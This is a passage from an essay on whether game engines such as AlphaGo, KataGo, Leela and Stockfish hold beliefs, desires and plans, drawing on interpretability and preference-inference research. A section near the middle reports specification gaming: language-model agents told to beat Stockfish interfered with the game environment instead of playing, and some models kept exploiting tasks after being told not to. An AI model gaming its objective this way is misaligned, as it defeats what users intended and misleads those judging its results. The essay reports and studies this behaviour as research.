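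A low score is also ambiguous, because the probes could use only a small part of each layer and may have missed information that the network spreads across many activations. There is also no score above which a network definitely has a concept. The study gives good evidence that AlphaZero's network contains much of what people consider when they judge a position, but weaker evidence that AlphaZero judges positions for the same reasons.

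### Move 78 and the estimate that stayed at 70%

When Lee Sedol played his wedge at move 78 of the fourth game, AlphaGo replied with a mistake at move 79. WGBH's *after three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo "thought" it was doing well at that point and came to a "realisation" only on move 87. He then explained that by those words he meant only the output of the value network, which was about 70% at move 79 and fell sharply at move 87.

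For eight moves, AlphaGo had what looks very much like a false belief. Spectators could see that its moves were poor, but only DeepMind's team could see that its evaluation of the position hadn't changed. The team could tell the evaluation had been wrong because it later dropped sharply and AlphaGo lost the game.

DeepMind's researchers suggested that the refutation may have been too deep in the search tree, or that the value network may have been trained on too few similar positions. Aja Huang, who placed AlphaGo's stones in the match, said in June 2016 that the team had fixed the problem and that a newer version answered move 78 correctly and kept its lead. If that answer does keep the lead, the 70% estimate may have been reasonable until AlphaGo chose the wrong reply. Nobody outside DeepMind can check this, because the company never released AlphaGo.

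Two days later, in the fifth game, AlphaGo seemed to blunder again when it made an exchange at move 58 that killed its own group. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, left open whether an early move in that game was a mistake or a creative new idea. In *Challenge Match*, DeepMind's published commentary, Fan Hui examined AlphaGo's data, found that its win rate had barely moved, and concluded that it was not confused in the way it had been in the fourth game. The dead stones later helped AlphaGo in the bottom corner, and by move 68 its win rate was above 70%.

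A steady win rate alone could not have settled the matter, since AlphaGo's estimate had also held steady just after its mistake in the fourth game. The later moves are better evidence, because AlphaGo's win rate rose to 76% at move 80, 84% at move 90 and 92% at move 144, and it won. Fan thought the false belief was Lee's. Lee felt he had gained a great deal when the group died, and Fan thought this was the main reason he later chose a safe move where he would normally have fought.

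In some positions, researchers can calculate the right answer without waiting for the result. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) used Go endgame puzzles that a special program can solve exactly, and compared KataGo's choices with perfect play. It reports a figure of 90.8% for KataGo on one set of perfectly solved games, so the engine still made mistakes at a stage where it is usually very reliable. Tables of solved chess endgames, which cover positions with up to seven pieces, allow the same kind of check.

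### Blocked positions in chess

Chess engines have long misjudged fortresses, which are defensive set-ups that the other side cannot break through even with far more material. In its 271-move loss to Nakamura, Rybka overvalued extra material that was useless while the position stayed closed.

Chess players discovered the problem by checking engines' evaluations of positions they knew to be drawn. Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko turned this into a test in 2012. In a winning position, an engine's evaluation tends to rise as it searches deeper, because it gets closer to winning more material or giving checkmate. In a fortress, the evaluation stays about the same at any depth. A person can therefore suspect a fortress from the pattern of evaluations, even when every one of them is high enough for an easy win.

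The Penrose Institute publicised an extreme example in 2017. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns against four pawns, a lead of 29 points by the usual count. But the queen and rooks are stuck behind a wall of pawns, and the bishops all move on dark squares. White can draw by leaving the wall alone and moving the king between light squares. Engines of the time evaluated the position as overwhelmingly good for Black.

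Tom Zahavy and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2023 that AlphaZero, which was trained by self-play, also did badly on positions of this kind. They found that it learned to handle them when its training games started from such positions. KataGo's developers had taken the same approach to loops. AlphaZero's network could represent the right answer, but ordinary self-play had included too few of these positions for it to learn them.

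Current engines are generally much better at closed positions, but fortresses can still mislead them. Stockfish gradually reduces its evaluation as a draw under the fifty-move rule approaches, but this adjustment depends only on the move count. So the engine may show a large advantage at first and reduce it only after many moves of shuffling.

### Is a number a belief?

Hassabis's explanation of his own tweet can be read as an objection to everything above. When he said AlphaGo thought it was doing well, he meant that a network had returned a certain number. The objection is that returning a number is not the same as having a belief, since a bathroom scale also returns numbers.

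The usual argument for calling an engine's estimate a belief is that it changes with the evidence and guides what the engine does. AlphaGo's search gave more playouts to moves with higher values, although the move it finally played didn't always have the highest value. A scale, by contrast, does nothing about the weight it measures. But a thermostat also responds to evidence and acts on it. McCarthy was happy to say that thermostats have beliefs, but anyone who disagrees will want a stricter test for belief.

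A thermostat responds to one quantity, while AlphaZero's estimate depends on material, king safety and many other features, which combine in ways no simple formula captures. KataGo's forecasts of who will own different parts of the board also affect each other. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) added a stone at a random empty point, recorded how the ownership map changed, and repeated this many times. The forecasts for groups and contested areas often shifted together, as a player's opinions about neighbouring groups would. The strength of these links had little to do with who was winning, so a 60% win rate can describe a settled board or one where everything is still in doubt.

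However, the ownership map is a weaker candidate for a belief than the value. Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo doesn't use it when choosing moves. Learning to predict ownership improved the network, but KataGo would choose the same moves with the map switched off.

Within a single turn, AlphaGo's search revises the estimate for the position on the board, because each playout adds a new evaluation to the average. The fall in its value at move 87 was not a revision of this kind, because the network was evaluating a different position from the one at move 79 and had not changed its assessment of the earlier one. The average produced by search is the part of the engine that behaves most like a belief, since it can be false, it responds to what the search finds, and it affects the choice of move.

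The network itself doesn't learn during a game. Lee could remember afterward that AlphaGo had misjudged his wedge, but if DeepMind's team had set up the position after move 79 again that evening, the network would have returned the same value, and would have continued to until they trained it further.

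## What does the machine want?

DeepMind's training rewarded AlphaGo and AlphaZero only for the result of a game, so in Go a win by half a point earned the same reward as a win by fifty. Human players usually like a big lead, partly because it leaves room for mistakes, and many misread AlphaGo's moves because they assumed it was also trying to build one.

### Why AlphaGo gave points away

In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo made endgame moves that gave up points for no visible reason, and commentators called them mistakes. The AI researcher Alex Irpan (2016), who wrote notes after each game, thought that the search might have missed something or that AlphaGo might have given up a few points to make its win more certain. He favoured the second explanation because AlphaGo won the game and chose its moves to maximise its chance of winning rather than its margin.

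Suppose AlphaGo has to choose between two moves:

- Move A wins by an average of 20 points in 80% of the lines that follow, and loses by an average of 1 point in the rest.
- Move B wins by half a point in 95% of lines, and loses by half a point in the rest.

The expected margins are:

$$A:\ 0.80 \times 20 - 0.20 \times 1 = 15.8 \qquad B:\ 0.95 \times 0.5 - 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.45$$

A player who wants points chooses A, but a player who only wants to win chooses B, because the value of B is $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.90$ and the value of A is $0.80 - 0.20 = 0.60$. To a spectator counting points, B looks like a blunder that gives up more than 15 points.

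This didn't satisfy everyone. In a forum thread from the week the match ended, *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame* (2016), one player argued that maximising territory is generally the way to maximise the chance of winning. He agreed that a player who is ahead can often play safe, but said many of these moves looked silly rather than safe.

He had a point, because the choice between A and B explains only the moves that make a win safer. The silly moves have another explanation. When the game is nearly over and AlphaGo is certain to win, a careful move and a careless one have almost the same value, and nothing in its aim favours the careful one. Michael Redmond, a professional who reviewed AlphaGo's games against itself, often found that the side leading by 1.5 or 2.5 points with twenty moves to go won by only half a point. Losing those points did not make the win any safer. A narrow win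 by AlphaGo is therefore poor evidence of a close game. It beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point in the first game of their 2017 match.

A player who cares only about winning also has no reason to lose by less. After AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning collapsed in the fourth game against Lee, it played threats that he could easily answer. Anders Kierulf, in *Wishful Thinking*, cites moves 87 and 161 and notes that such threats lose points or use up opportunities for later. Irpan thought AlphaGo predicted that it would lose to an opponent as strong as itself, so its best remaining chance was a blunder, however unlikely. He had seen the same thing in his own tic-tac-toe program. When its opponent threatened to complete a line in two places, the program blocked neither and started a line elsewhere, which could help only if the opponent failed to complete its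 own. A person in AlphaGo's position would have limited the damage and waited for Lee to slip. Irpan trusted this explanation more than any other, though he considered all such explanations guesswork.

By the fifth game, commentators were using AlphaGo's style to guess its evaluation. They took aggressive moves as a sign that it rated its position as losing, and slack moves as a sign that it rated its position as ahead. Irpan saw some truth in this but thought the connection was loose.

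### KataGo's taste for points

KataGo does care about the margin, because Wu added a term for it. If $x$ is the final margin, KataGo's search tries to maximise the average of:

$$u(x) = \text{sign}(x) + c \cdot \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right)$$

The first part is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second part, $x_0$ is the margin the network predicts when the search begins, $b$ is the width of the board, and $c$ sets how much points matter. Wu started training with $c$ at 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days.

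On a full-size board, with an expected margin of 8 points and $c$ at 0.4, move A now scores about 0.69 and move B about 0.80, so KataGo still chooses B. But if two moves are both certain to win, one by 12 points and the other by 4, they score about 1.05 and 0.95, and KataGo chooses the larger win. Those 8 extra points count as much as about 5 percentage points of win rate. The curve flattens far from the expected margin, so 8 points added to an unexpected gain of 100 would count only as much as about a fifth of a percentage point. This keeps KataGo from gambling on huge but unlikely gains.

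Wu wanted KataGo to be more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap. An engine that gives a large handicap starts with a win rate near zero, and if it maximises only its chance of winning, it can hardly tell good moves from bad ones. The score term rewards it for catching up gradually. This may also partly explain why KataGo, as Shin Jinseo remarked, takes no desperate risks when it is behind.

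KataGo also needed training in handicap games. In 5% of its training games, Black received free moves at the start, up to three on a full board. In 90% of these, the program adjusted komi to compensate White, so Black kept the full advantage in only about one in 200 training games.

A slack endgame move from AlphaGo was a sign that the game was already decided. KataGo's score term discourages such moves, so when KataGo plays one, a mistake is a more likely explanation.

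### Avoiding draws

Chess engines can't win by more or less, but they can treat draws differently. Leela has a setting, the draw score $d$, that changes the value of a position to:

$$v = P(\text{win}) - P(\text{loss}) + d \cdot P(\text{draw})$$

At $d = 0$, this is ordinary chess. At $d = -1$, White counts a draw as a loss, as in an Armageddon game, a tie-break that Black wins if the game is drawn. Suppose White can choose a quiet line that wins 30% of the time and otherwise draws, or a sharp one that wins 50%, draws 10% and loses 40%. In ordinary chess, the quiet line is better because it is worth 0.30 and the sharp line 0.10. At $d = -1$, the quiet line is worth −0.40 and the sharp line 0, so Leela chooses the sharp line.

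The first version of this setting, in 2020, was disappointing. It hardly changed Leela's choice of openings, and White's winning chances between strong engines were too slim for Armageddon to work well. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) introduced a more ambitious setting called contempt. The user enters the two players' ratings, and Leela adjusts its estimated chances of a win, draw and loss accordingly. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, compares this to telling Leela that the opponent is rated 400 points lower and asking for ideas on how to beat such a player.

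Leela might have a choice between repeating the position for a draw and complicating the game. Against an equal opponent, complicating the game might win 30% of the time and lose 40%, so the draw is better. Against a much weaker one, it might win 60% and lose 15%, so Leela plays on.

Leela's draw score changes a desire, while its contempt setting changes only a belief about the opponent. Someone watching would say in both cases that Leela wanted to avoid a draw.

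### Playing without a queen

Contempt is most useful in odds games, where the stronger side starts without a piece. Engines used to do badly at these. *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that Komodo Dragon, a strong engine, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three matches where it gave grandmasters knight odds. An engine that assumes perfect replies rates all its moves as losing, so it has little basis for choosing the ones a person would find hard to answer.

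Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023) announced a public version of Leela that starts without a knight and plays as if it were rated 3300 and its opponent 2800. In one month it scored about 92% in more than 1,100 games against players with an average rating of 2389. Sadler observed that playing the best moves matters much less in these games than creating and keeping tension. Leela often also sacrifices a couple of pawns, which makes its position even worse but improves its chances of winning.

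The project's developers then trained special networks for odds games and changed the search. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, describes a strange problem with Leela's ordinary search at queen odds. Searching more positions helped at first and then made the results worse. These are its win percentages against a fixed opponent, with the ordinary search and with Joshi's replacement:

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
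|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

In ordinary tree search, both sides' moves improve as the search goes on. If Leela sets a trap, the search soon finds the reply that avoids it, sends most later playouts there, and rates the trap as ineffective. Search-contempt stops improving the opponent's replies after a small number of playouts. If 40% of the playouts have by then gone to a reply that falls into the trap, the search keeps sending 40% there, even after later playouts show that the reply loses. Leela's own moves keep improving. Joshi reports that this added about 150 rating points against people online.

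The aim was the same in both columns of the table. Nearly all the difference between them came from what the search assumed about the opponent, and that assumption made Leela look much more intent on winning.

By late 2025, Leela was beating very strong players despite starting without a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives its record in blitz (games of a few minutes a side) against grandmasters in the world's top 50 as 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses. In Jerusalem, 17 players with an average rating of 2166 had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed. Leela won 18 of the 31 games at rook odds, drew 8 and lost 5. Every player who beat it had an accuracy of at least 97% on Lichess's measure, and some players lost with 90% to 92%.

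Leela also let weaker players escape with draws. It was set up to play against someone strong enough to score 50% at these odds, so if the opening went badly, it rated a draw by repetition as a good result. Weaker players accepted the draw, while stronger ones played on and often lost. A spectator might have concluded that Leela respected the weaker players more, when the difference came from the players' own choices.

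In early 2026, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could win a 30-game series against Leela when it gave up its queen for a knight. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, he writes in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), so he allowed everyone an extra second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, then finished with a winning score, 20 to 14. Leela often played for closed positions in which it was hard to win without giving material back, and beating it took more than 70 moves on average.

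### One set of moves, three sets of desires

Leela's users know which settings they have chosen. Someone who saw only the moves would have to work out the aim and the opponent model together, and many combinations would fit the moves. The commentators had the same problem with AlphaGo's endgames, which looked like either bad play aimed at points or good play aimed at something else.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is completely general. Their subject was human preferences, but the proof applies equally to Stockfish. Here are three readings of its play:

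1. Stockfish wants to win, and it is very good at choosing moves that help it win.
2. Stockfish wants to lose, and it always chooses the move that serves this wish worst.
3. Stockfish wants nothing, and it follows a rule that gives a move for every position.

All three predict the same move in every position, so no number of games can decide between them.

In the proof, a reward function $R$ says how much the agent wants each outcome, and a policy $\pi$ says what it does in every situation. A planner $p$ connects them by turning a reward function into a policy, well or badly. An explanation of the agent is a pair $(p, R)$, and it fits the behaviour if:

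$$p(R) = \pi$$

The first reading is such a pair. To get the second, define a reversed planner $-p$ that does with any reward what $p$ would do with its opposite, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

The two reversals cancel out. The third reading pairs a reward of zero with a planner that always produces $\pi$, whatever the reward. Because this planner ignores the reward, a desire for draws or for very long games would fit just as well, so any goal can fit any behaviour.

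More observation wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even for an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every situation. The choice of reading also matters, because a trainer who acted on the second one would try to help Stockfish lose.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help us rule out the second and third readings, even though both seem absurdly contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair.

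The third reading is at most a few instructions longer than the simplest possible explanation, which is the shortest program that describes a planner and a reward fitting Stockfish's play. One extra instruction applies that planner to that reward and produces Stockfish's policy. A couple more turn the policy into a planner that ignores its input and set the reward to zero. The second reading needs only two more minus signs than the first.

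For people, Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the sensible reading takes much longer to write down than the empty ones. It has to include each of a person's biases, such as how much an irrelevant number affects the price she would pay for chocolate. They support this with informal arguments and call it a conjecture. The claim is less convincing for a chess engine, whose aim takes one line to write down and whose search takes a few pages. Choosing the simplest reading may therefore give the wrong answer for a person, but for Stockfish the readings are probably about equally simple.

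Several replies try to rescue simplicity:

- Program length depends on the programming language, and in some language the sensible reading is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but in any language that can express their few operations briefly, the empty readings stay near the minimum.
- We could also count how long the program takes to run. But a rule that ignores rewards runs as fast as the behaviour it describes.
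- We could require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes the third reading, whose reward is trivial, but it doesn't exclude mixtures of several empty readings. It also leaves the second untouched, since a minus sign adds almost nothing to either part.

A better objection is that people infer each other's desires all the time and mostly agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that we can do this because we share assumptions about what people tend to want and how rational they are. They call these normative assumptions and argue that observation alone can't supply them. Dennett's intentional stance depends on one, because it starts by supposing that the system is rational. (Whether we could ever learn the mind of an alien that shared none of our assumptions is a further question.)

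#### Looking inside

We might do better by examining how the agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and must decide whether to call his bet. She has an excellent hand, but Bob is playing very confidently. Opposite desires could lead her to call. She may want money and call because her cards will probably win, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and call because his confidence suggests that his cards are better.

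If Alice were a program, we could read the code to see which of two versions she was. One would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below 50%. Reading the code would settle the question as long as the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really was her chance of winning.

A programmer could reverse the sign of every evaluation in the chess engine Stockfish and make the search look for the lowest number instead of the highest. Stockfish would play the same moves, and nobody would say it now wanted to lose. We can find out what the numbers mean by comparing them with the results of games, but we can call a result good or bad for Stockfish only if we already know which result it is trying to achieve.

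We can change the score Leela assigns to a draw, an experiment that nobody can do with a person. If we lower it and Leela starts to avoid draws, that is evidence against the idea that Leela follows a fixed rule and wants nothing. A determined sceptic could still say that the draw score is one more input to the rule. The result also wouldn't rule out the idea that Leela wants the opposite of what its moves suggest and always chooses wrongly, because that idea predicts the same change.

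### What the rules supply

We rarely have to ask what a chess engine's goal is, because the rules state that checkmate wins. A visitor who watched thousands of games without knowing this rule couldn't tell who had succeeded by counting checkmates, since each one involves both a player who delivers it and a player who receives it. The visitor could even assume that the aim is to be checkmated, read the rating list in reverse, and conclude that Stockfish is the worst player in the world.

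The visitor might object that beginners, who would now be the experts, protect their kings far more than such a game requires. This objection assumes that players are reasonably good at getting what they want, and the proof shows that we have to supply that kind of assumption ourselves.

Chess and Go avoid the problem only because people tell us the aim. The rules give the aim of the game, and the trainers say what they rewarded. We need both because a program's aim can differ from the game's. Under the rules of Go, a half-point win counts as much as any other, but KataGo's search scores larger wins higher. In ordinary chess, a draw is worth half a point to each side, but a user can set Leela to score it as a loss.

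People's aims also differ from the aim of the game. The players in Kaufman's challenge found it fairly easy to draw with Leela, but they needed more wins than losses to earn the prize. Alice might have cared much less about her poker chips than about Bob.

### Winning without playing

AlphaZero could affect the result of a chess game only by making legal moves, so it couldn't win without getting a +1 in its training record, or get the +1 without winning. For that reason, we can't tell which of the two it was trying to get.

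Language-model agents can have options other than playing the game. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, told several of them to win at chess against Stockfish and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some interfered with the game instead. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 were quick to do this, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so when prompted.

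Interfering was a sensible approach if the agent's aim was a recorded win, but it achieved nothing if the aim was to beat Stockfish at chess, because changing the game by means other than moves doesn't count as beating an opponent. The people who wrote the instruction wanted the agent to beat Stockfish at chess, and a human player would almost certainly have understood this.

Researchers call such behaviour specification gaming: a system scores well on the measure used to judge it by doing something its developers or users didn't intend. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner looked for it in eight settings, none of them chess (*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, 2026). In one, an agent could reach its sales quota only by recording an invalid sale. Every leading model they tested gamed the measure at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so the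 most and the two Claude models the least.

They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reasoning its way to a successful result. The trained models gamed the measure 32% to 170% more often.

The chess-playing agents may have wanted to win by any means. They may instead have wanted to follow the instruction and misunderstood what it allowed, or they may have repeated habits that training had rewarded, without having either aim. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues have some evidence on whether models misunderstand what is allowed. Gaming fell substantially when they told models explicitly not to exploit a particular feature of the task, or gave them a way to stop if they couldn't complete it. Misunderstanding may therefore explain part of the behaviour, but it can't easily explain the rest, because some models went on exploiting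 the feature after being told not to.

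## Does the machine intend its later moves?

A chess player who wants to win has to decide how, perhaps by attacking the king or by trading pieces and winning the endgame. She then chooses her next few moves to carry out that plan. People look for such plans in engines' games too, as DeepMind's researchers did after AlphaGo's move 37.

An engine like Leela could hold a plan in two places. One is the search tree, which contains lines of future moves that any user can print. The other is the network, which can choose a move in one pass without search. If the network has a plan, researchers have to find it in the activations.

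### What makes a plan an intention

Michael Bratman argued in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) that people settle on plans in advance, and that these plans guide what they do later. Sometimes people plan to take one of several options they find equally attractive. Their desires and beliefs alone couldn't guide them to that option, because they didn't favour it over the others. Bratman therefore rejected the view, held by some philosophers, that intending something is just a matter of having the right desires and beliefs.

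Intentions also have to be consistent with each other. Bratman could rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish his paper today, even if he knew he couldn't do both. Intending both would be irrational, because no single plan could include the two. Likewise, a chess player can want to trade queens and also want to attack with her queen, but she can't sensibly intend both.

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) used these ideas to design an artificial agent whose plans limit how much it has to think. Someone who has decided to go to a meeting works out how to get there, ignores options that would make her miss it, and assumes in her other decisions that she will be there. Similarly, a chess player who has decided to attack on the kingside can concentrate on getting a rook there and ignore an undefended pawn on the other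 side.

This works only if the plan is fairly stable, because an agent that reconsidered its plan after every small event would save itself no thought. But an agent that never reconsidered would miss important changes, so the design includes a mechanism that makes the agent reconsider when something important enough happens.

### The line on the screen

The obvious candidate for an engine's plan is its principal variation, the best line of play its search has found for both sides. The later moves in this line help determine the present one. In a minimax search, the score of the chosen move is the score of the position at the end of the line, so a rook sacrifice may get its whole score from a checkmate four moves later. AlphaZero's search includes its evaluations of the later positions in the average it uses to value the first move.

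It is less clear that the engine has settled on those later moves. Bratman and colleagues distinguish the plans an agent has adopted from the recipes it merely knows, and the principal variation is closer to a recipe. Half of its moves are predictions of what the opponent will play, and the search tree contains different continuations in case the opponent plays something else. If the engine's knight attacks a queen and a rook at once, the engine will usually take whichever piece the opponent leaves, but the principal variation shows only one of the two captures.

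The last moves of the line may also rest on very little search. Suppose an engine uses 800 playouts, and at each step 60% of the remaining playouts follow the most popular move. After eight steps, only about 13 playouts are left ($800 \times 0.6^8$). A user who reads the eighth move as part of the engine's plan is relying on a choice backed by few playouts.

Within a single turn, the line focuses the engine's calculation somewhat as a plan would. Engines such as Stockfish search repeatedly, going deeper each time, and Chessprogramming Wiki's *Principal Variation* explains that each pass begins with the line from the previous one. Finding a good line early lets the engine discard bad alternatives faster, but it can still examine others and choose one of them.

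### Starting again at every move

Once the opponent has replied, the engine searches again. Leela and KataGo usually keep the still-relevant part of the old tree, which gives the expected follow-up a head start in playouts. The engine can still drop the old line as soon as another move looks better. It needs no special reason to reconsider, because the earlier search did not commit it to that line.

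By Bratman's standard, the engine doesn't intend the moves in its principal variation, because they influence its present move without committing it to any later one.

A chess engine can work out each move afresh with little disadvantage. Bratman and colleagues accept that an agent with unlimited resources might work out the best action afresh at every instant. Real agents need plans partly because the world can change while they think. The chessboard doesn't change during a player's turn, although the clock runs, and an engine can examine millions of positions in that time. A person can't, so a plan is much more useful to her.

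An engine's play can still look planned. If the best idea is to bring a rook across the board in three moves, each new search will probably find it again. An opponent can therefore use the principal variation as a forecast. But a person might continue a failing attack because they have already given up a pawn for it, and the opponent shouldn't expect the engine to do the same.

Recalculating may work less well for an engine when many moves have the same score. A person can pick one of several equally good plans and stick to it, but an engine may start one and then switch to another. This may partly explain why X3D Fritz moved its pieces aimlessly in the blocked position against Kasparov, though its short search would have been enough to cause this.

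### Does the network look ahead by itself?

Leela's network plays strongly even without search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether it only recognises patterns in the current position or also works out future moves within a single pass. They adapted the network to use only the current position, and it played just as well. Nothing could then carry over from one move to the next, so any plan had to come from the current position.

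They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning move and a recorded best line. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- A much smaller Leela network gave none of the player's moves in the line more than a 10% probability.
- The full network gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The small network gave the opponent's first reply at least 50%, so that there was one clear line to look for.

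About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count a move by either side as one move, so the rook move is the third. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply goes to the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece.

#### Swapping activations

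For each puzzle, the team made a slightly altered version by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose a change that ruined the winning move according to the full network but hardly affected the small network. They then ran the full network on the original puzzle but replaced the activations for one square, at one layer, with those from the altered version. If the winning move's probability fell sharply, the replaced activations had carried information that the network needed.

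They measured the fall in log odds:

$$\text{log odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At layer 10, replacing the activations on the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the altered square and the square where the first move lands, replacing the activations on the most influential other square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to about 37%. In the puzzle with the knight, the choice of g6 therefore depended heavily on information stored at h4.

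#### Switching off one link

Each layer of the network has 24 attention heads, which are separate channels for passing information between squares. Each head has 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. One head in layer 12 mattered more than any other, and it often passed information from the square of the third move to the square of the first move.

Jenner and colleagues set only that weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million such weights in the network. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%, though in most puzzles the drop was smaller. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

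Other heads connect squares that a particular kind of piece could move between. The team found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from passing on information from the square where the rook would land. In 60% of the puzzles they tested, blocking the heads for the piece that made the third move lowered the log odds by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces did little. This suggests that the network uses these heads to compute what a piece could do after it has moved.

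#### Reading the third move

Finally, the team trained a probe to predict the square of the third move from the network's activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a network with random parameters. The 92% figure applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clear line, so it doesn't show the network represents a definite third move in every position.

The team reported that all these effects were generally weaker when the opponent's reply went to a different square from the first move. They couldn't explain why the squares of the opponent's moves seemed to matter so little, and they didn't test whether the network compares one line of play with another.

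### Longer lines and alternative lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied the same network on longer puzzles. The square of the fifth move (the player's third) also affected the network's choice of first move in most types of puzzle. A probe found the square of the seventh move poorly, but better than on a random network.

The effect depended on how the squares in the line were related. The fifth move mattered a lot when the opponent had just captured on the square of the third move, but hardly at all when the player was recapturing on the square where the opponent had just moved. The important head in layer 12 responded to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurred at the start of the line or later, so the head seems to have learned something about sequences of moves that applies at more than one point in the line.

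Cruz also tested Leela on 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to which the network gave roughly equal probability. When he disturbed the activations on the square of the third move in one line, the network often became more likely to choose the first move of the other line. This is some evidence that it compares the two lines, which a player has to do before settling on one.

### Forgotten puzzles

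Sandmann and colleagues found many puzzles in which the network computed a winning line but, contrary to what we would expect, didn't play the first move.

The researchers read a move from a middle layer by removing what all the later layers would have added, as they did when rating each layer's play. In one puzzle that the network solved, the raw input favoured queen moves, the early layers favoured captures, and layer 9 favoured checks. Layer 12 favoured a quiet rook move, but the full network chose the right move, a knight sacrifice.

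In other puzzles, a middle layer chose the winning move but the full network chose a different one. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles, and collected 8,648 of them, along with 23,601 solved ones, using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner's team. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network found each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played, so the network missed only the first move.

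The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the lines ended in checkmate.

#### The look-ahead still works

Perhaps the network did not look ahead in these positions, and a middle layer found the right move by luck. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by repeating Jenner's experiments on the forgotten puzzles.

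The results were similar, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. Switching off the link in layer 12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The network represented the winning continuation and used it, but not enough to rank the winning move first.

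Sandmann and colleagues found that the network's own value estimate also favoured the correct move. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the player's estimated chance of winning was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. A program that compared the estimates for both moves would almost always have played the correct one.

#### A preference for safety

The team suspected that the last layers had learned to prefer safe moves. They took four measures of safety and aggression from Stockfish 8's old formula, such as the safety of the player's own king. If $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives move $m$, and $\Delta c_m$ is how much the move changes one of these measures, the layer's preference is:

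$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

Suppose a layer gives 70% probability to a move that improves the king's safety by 20 centipawns and 30% to one that reduces it by 10. Its preference for king safety is then $0.7 \times 20 - 0.3 \times 10 = 11$ centipawns. The early and middle layers put more weight on making threats and exposing the opponent's king. The later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

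To test whether this preference caused the forgetting, Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's activations at layer 13 in a direction that made it give less weight to the opponent's threats. They had calculated the direction from ordinary positions, not from puzzles. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

The change may have helped partly by making the network more aggressive in general, since the answer to a puzzle is often a sacrifice. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let the network solve 519 more but made it fail 129 that it had solved before. The network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change did more than recover answers the network had already found. But random changes to the activations helped much less, which supports the idea that a preference for safety is a large part of the cause.

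The team ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles to see what the network would have learned to play if those positions had come up in training. The search gave the correct move 93.1% of its playouts on average, so the training target wasn't at fault. Most sacrifices in ordinary games are probably bad, so a preference for safety is sensible in general but sometimes wrong. With enough search, the complete engine also solves forgotten puzzles. The team tested these causes on one network, but found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks too.

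### What a forgotten plan says about intention

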